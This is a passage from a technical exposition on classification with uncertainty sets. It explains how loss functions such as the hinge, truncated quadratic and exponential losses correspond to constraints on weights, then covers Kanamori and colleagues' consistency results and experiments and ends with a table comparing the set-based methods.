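This is a minimum-distance problem with a penalty on the weights. For each class, the uncertainty set U[c] consists of the weighted averages whose penalty is at most c. Minimising c₊ + c₋ + λ‖p − q‖ determines the sizes of the sets as well as the points p and q, whereas in ordinary minimum-distance problems the sets are fixed in advance. A larger λ puts more emphasis on distance and leads to larger sets.

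The table works this out for three losses. A class has n of the m training points, and the sums run over that class.

| Loss ℓ(z) | Conjugate ℓ*(a), for a ≥ 0 | Limit on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(2z/ν, 0) | 0 up to a = 2/ν, infinite beyond | αᵢ ≤ 2/(νm) |
| Truncated quadratic, max(1 + z, 0)² | a²/4 − a | Σαᵢ² ≤ 4(c + 1)/m |
| Exponential, eᶻ | a ln a − a | Σαᵢ ln(nαᵢ) ≤ c + 1 + ln(n/m) |

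The hinge loss gives the reduced hulls of the nu-SVM, which do not depend on c. The exponential loss, used by AdaBoost, gives a set that limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and equal weights.

At the optimum, a smooth loss gives point i the weight αᵢ = ℓ′(ξᵢ)/m, so a point far on the wrong side gets a large weight if the loss is steep there. The hinge loss has a constant slope, which caps the weight. The quadratic and exponential losses have no cap, but they differ greatly in how much they penalize concentrating the weight on a few points. Suppose a class has 500 of 1,000 training points. Moving from equal weights to all the weight on one point raises the penalty by about 250 with the quadratic loss and by only ln 500, or 6.2, with the exponential loss. The units of the two penalties are not strictly comparable, but the first increase grows in proportion to the data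 and the second only logarithmically. The weak penalty under the exponential loss fits AdaBoost's sensitivity to wrong labels.

### The ellipsoid behind the quadratic loss

The limit on Σαᵢ² leads back to the ellipsoids of the MPM. Take a point z and look for the weights with the smallest sum of squares that add up to one and have z as their weighted average, allowing negative weights for now. Let x̄ be the mean of the class's n points and S their covariance matrix, with division by n. Write αᵢ = 1/n + βᵢ, so that the βᵢ add up to zero and Σβᵢ(xᵢ − x̄) = z − x̄. One solution is

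βᵢ = (1/n)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(z − x̄).

Any other solution adds a vector at right angles to this one, which can only increase the sum of squares. With M for the Mahalanobis distance of z from x̄, the sum Σβᵢ² is M²/n, and therefore

Σαᵢ² ≥ (1 + M²)/n.

If Σαᵢ² is at most s, every point in the set has M² ≤ ns − 1. The set therefore lies inside an ellipsoid with the same shape as the class's spread. It also lies inside the convex hull, because the weights cannot be negative.

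The set may be smaller than the overlap of the hull and the ellipsoid. Suppose a class has a single measurement and training points at −1, 0 and 1. For z = 1, the lower bound on the sum of squared weights is 0.83. But without negative weights, only putting all the weight on the last point gives z = 1, and the sum is then 1. With s = 0.9, the point 1 therefore belongs to both the hull and the ellipsoid but not to the set.

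### Why more data may not help a fixed set

A classification method is consistent if its error rate approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows. Kanamori and colleagues point out that the MPM and its maximum-margin version are not consistent in general.

One reason is that their sets don't account for how common each class is. Suppose an input is a single number with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, a mean of 0.5 in the positive class and a mean of −0.5 in the negative class. The MPM puts the boundary at zero, which misclassifies 31% of each class. If only 20% of inputs are positive, moving the boundary to 1.39 lowers the overall error rate to 18.6%. More data make the estimates of the means and variances more precise, but the MPM's boundary stays at zero. This is a fault only if the aim is to make few errors overall rather than to protect each class.

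Minimising an average loss avoids the problem. As the training set grows, its average loss approaches the expected loss, which reflects the class proportions and every region of the input space. If the loss is suitable, the classifier that minimises the expected loss assigns each input its more probable label.

An uncertainty set need not correspond to an average loss, because its dual is a joint penalty on all the shortfalls, which may not split into one term per training point. Kanamori and colleagues therefore revise the set by replacing the function of the weights that defines it with a sum of separate functions, one per weight. They choose the sum to match the original function wherever all the weights are equal. If the original function is already such a sum, the revision changes nothing.

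If the original penalty is αᵀCα for some positive definite matrix C, the revised penalty is a multiple of Σαᵢ², whatever C is. The revised set is therefore the one for the truncated quadratic loss. Similarly, the revision replaces an ellipsoid of any orientation around the class mean with one that follows the spread of the training points. This is an improvement if the original ellipsoid fitted badly, but the revision also discards any real knowledge in C, such as which measurements are unreliable.

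The revised MPM set has a quadratic loss. If the set also allows for errors in the estimated mean, the loss has a linear stretch around zero, where it looks more like the hinge loss. The length of this stretch depends on h, the allowed error divided by the distance between the class means.

### Conditions for consistency

The final journal version, Kanamori, Takeda and Suzuki (2013), in *Conjugate Relation between Loss Functions and Uncertainty Sets in Classification Problems*, proves that the classifier for a loss-matched set is consistent under these conditions:

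- The inputs come from a compact space, and the kernel is continuous and universal, which means that it can approximate any continuous function. The Gaussian kernel is universal and polynomial kernels are not.
- For some positive share of inputs, both labels have a probability above a fixed minimum.
- The loss is convex, non-negative and never decreasing, and its slope grows without limit.
- The loss is differentiable with a positive slope at every z ≥ −ℓ(0)/2, and a low expected loss implies a low error rate, uniformly over these values of ρ.
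- The limit λ grows with the number of training points m, but slowly enough for training averages to remain reliable.

For the Gaussian kernel and measurements between 0 and 1, λ can grow like m raised to any power below ¼ with the truncated quadratic loss, but only like ln m raised to a power below one with the exponential loss.

The second condition is surprising because it rules out perfectly predictable labels, which ought to be the easy case. It does so because the proof needs a finite minimum, and with such labels, raising ρ may keep lowering the objective forever. The third condition excludes the hinge loss, so the theorem does not cover the nu-SVM. According to Kanamori and colleagues, Steinwart proved in 2003 that the nu-SVM is consistent if ν is set to twice the lowest possible error rate, which is unknown before training.

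Matching a set to a loss has another benefit, which is that scores can be turned into probabilities. At the best score f for an input x, small changes to f do not affect the expected loss, and this implies

P(+1 | x) = ℓ′(ρ + f)/(ℓ′(ρ + f) + ℓ′(ρ − f)).

The function that converts scores to probabilities is a logistic curve for the exponential loss and a straight line between 0 and 1 for the truncated quadratic loss. The hinge loss has only two slopes, so its scores can show which label is more probable but not by how much.

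### Experiments with revised sets

Kanamori and colleagues compared the C-SVM, the MPM and the revised sets, all with a Gaussian kernel. They also included an "unbiased" MPM, which keeps the MPM's direction but chooses b to minimise the number of training errors. The artificial data came from two overlapping Gaussian classes in the plane, with 400 training points.

In the 2012 version, with 20% positive inputs, the MPM had an error rate of 26.0% and the C-SVM 15.8%. Predicting "negative" every time would have given 20%, so the MPM did worse than a rule that ignores the input. The revised sets gave about 16%. The unbiased MPM gave 16.5%, which shows that most of the MPM's extra error came from the offset. When the classes were equally common, all the methods had error rates between 25.1% and 25.5%.

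The 13 benchmark data sets are a harder test of the direction w. The table shows error rates from both versions of the paper, for the revised set without an allowance for errors in the mean. The averages are unweighted.

| Data set | Unbiased MPM, 2012 | Revised set, 2012 | Unbiased MPM, 2013 | Revised set, 2013 | C-SVM, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 25.7% | 17.3% | 25.8% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
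| Breast cancer | 34.0% | 28.1% | 33.3% | 26.6% | 27.0% |
| Flare-solar | 35.7% | 36.8% | 35.6% | 34.1% | 33.7% |
| Titanic | 22.4% | 23.5% | 22.5% | 22.6% | 22.5% |
| Average of all 13 | 17.4% | 15.3% | 17.5% | 14.8% | 14.8% |

In 2012 the revised set gave a lower error rate than the unbiased MPM on 10 of the 13 data sets, but a clearly higher one on Flare-solar and Titanic. Kanamori and colleagues attributed the higher error rates to duplicate inputs. Flare-solar's 666 training points contain only 76 different inputs, and Titanic's 150 contain only 11, so the revised set may describe these classes poorly.

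The 2013 results make that explanation doubtful. On the same 13 datasets, the revised set won on 12, including Flare-solar, and was about level on Titanic. The earlier version chose b by counting training errors, while the later one learned b together with w, and this change may have removed the failures.

The MPM also has no limit on the length of w, whereas the revised method sets a limit λ and tunes it by cross-validation. The large gain on Heart, which has only 170 training points, could come from that limit as much as from the shape of the set.

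The revised sets did not beat the C-SVM overall. With the allowance for errors in the mean (h = 1), they were significantly better on four data sets and significantly worse on three. They were better at estimating probabilities. Kanamori and colleagues report that, on the artificial data with 20% positives, the estimated probability of a positive label was off by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.4 for the C-SVM.

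### The sets compared

The table lists the main sets from all the sections. "Convex" means standard solvers find the best solution, and δ is the distance that overlapping sets would have to move apart.

| Set and method | What the set represents | Optimisation problem | Guarantee | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hulls (hard-margin SVM) | Weighted averages of the training inputs | Convex, quadratic | Every point of both hulls is on its correct side | Overlapping hulls; new inputs outside them |
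| Reduced hulls (nu-SVM) | Averages with capped weights | Convex, quadratic | At most a fraction ν of training points are margin errors | Overlap at the chosen ν; distant corrupted points |
| Overlapping reduced hulls (extended nu-SVM) | The same averages | Not convex | With the halfway boundary, no average is more than δ/2 on the wrong side | A search that stops at a poor direction |
| One ellipsoid per class (MPM) | All distributions with a given mean and covariance | Convex, second-order cone | Error of at most 1/(1 + κ²) in each class | Wrong means or covariances |
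| One ellipsoid for the difference (Fisher) | Differences between positive and negative inputs | Least squares | At most 1/(1 + ζ²) of pairs in the wrong order | Wrong means or covariances |
| Limits on feature averages (minimax risk classifier) | Distributions that nearly match the training averages | Linear program | Overall error of at most the minimax risk | Tolerances that are too small; new class proportions |
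| Confidence regions | At least 95% of a class's new inputs | Calibration, then minimum distance | At most 5% errors in each class | Overlapping regions; a shift within a class |
| Sets around training points (robust SVM) | Measurement errors | Convex | Separable training points keep their labels under every allowed error | Larger errors; new inputs far from the training points |
| Wasserstein sets | Distributions near the training data | Convex, hinge loss plus norm penalty | Upper limit on the expected hinge loss | A true distribution outside the radius; changed labels |
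| Boxes around images (adversarial training) | Attacks of limited size | Not convex | Only for images with a certificate | Attacks outside the box |
| Reweighted groups | Changes in group proportions | Convex for convex losses and linear scores | Limits the average training loss for every allowed mix | Changes within a group |
| Sets matched to a loss | Averages with a charge on the weights | Convex | Error approaches the lowest possible as data grow | Too little data; a distribution that changes |
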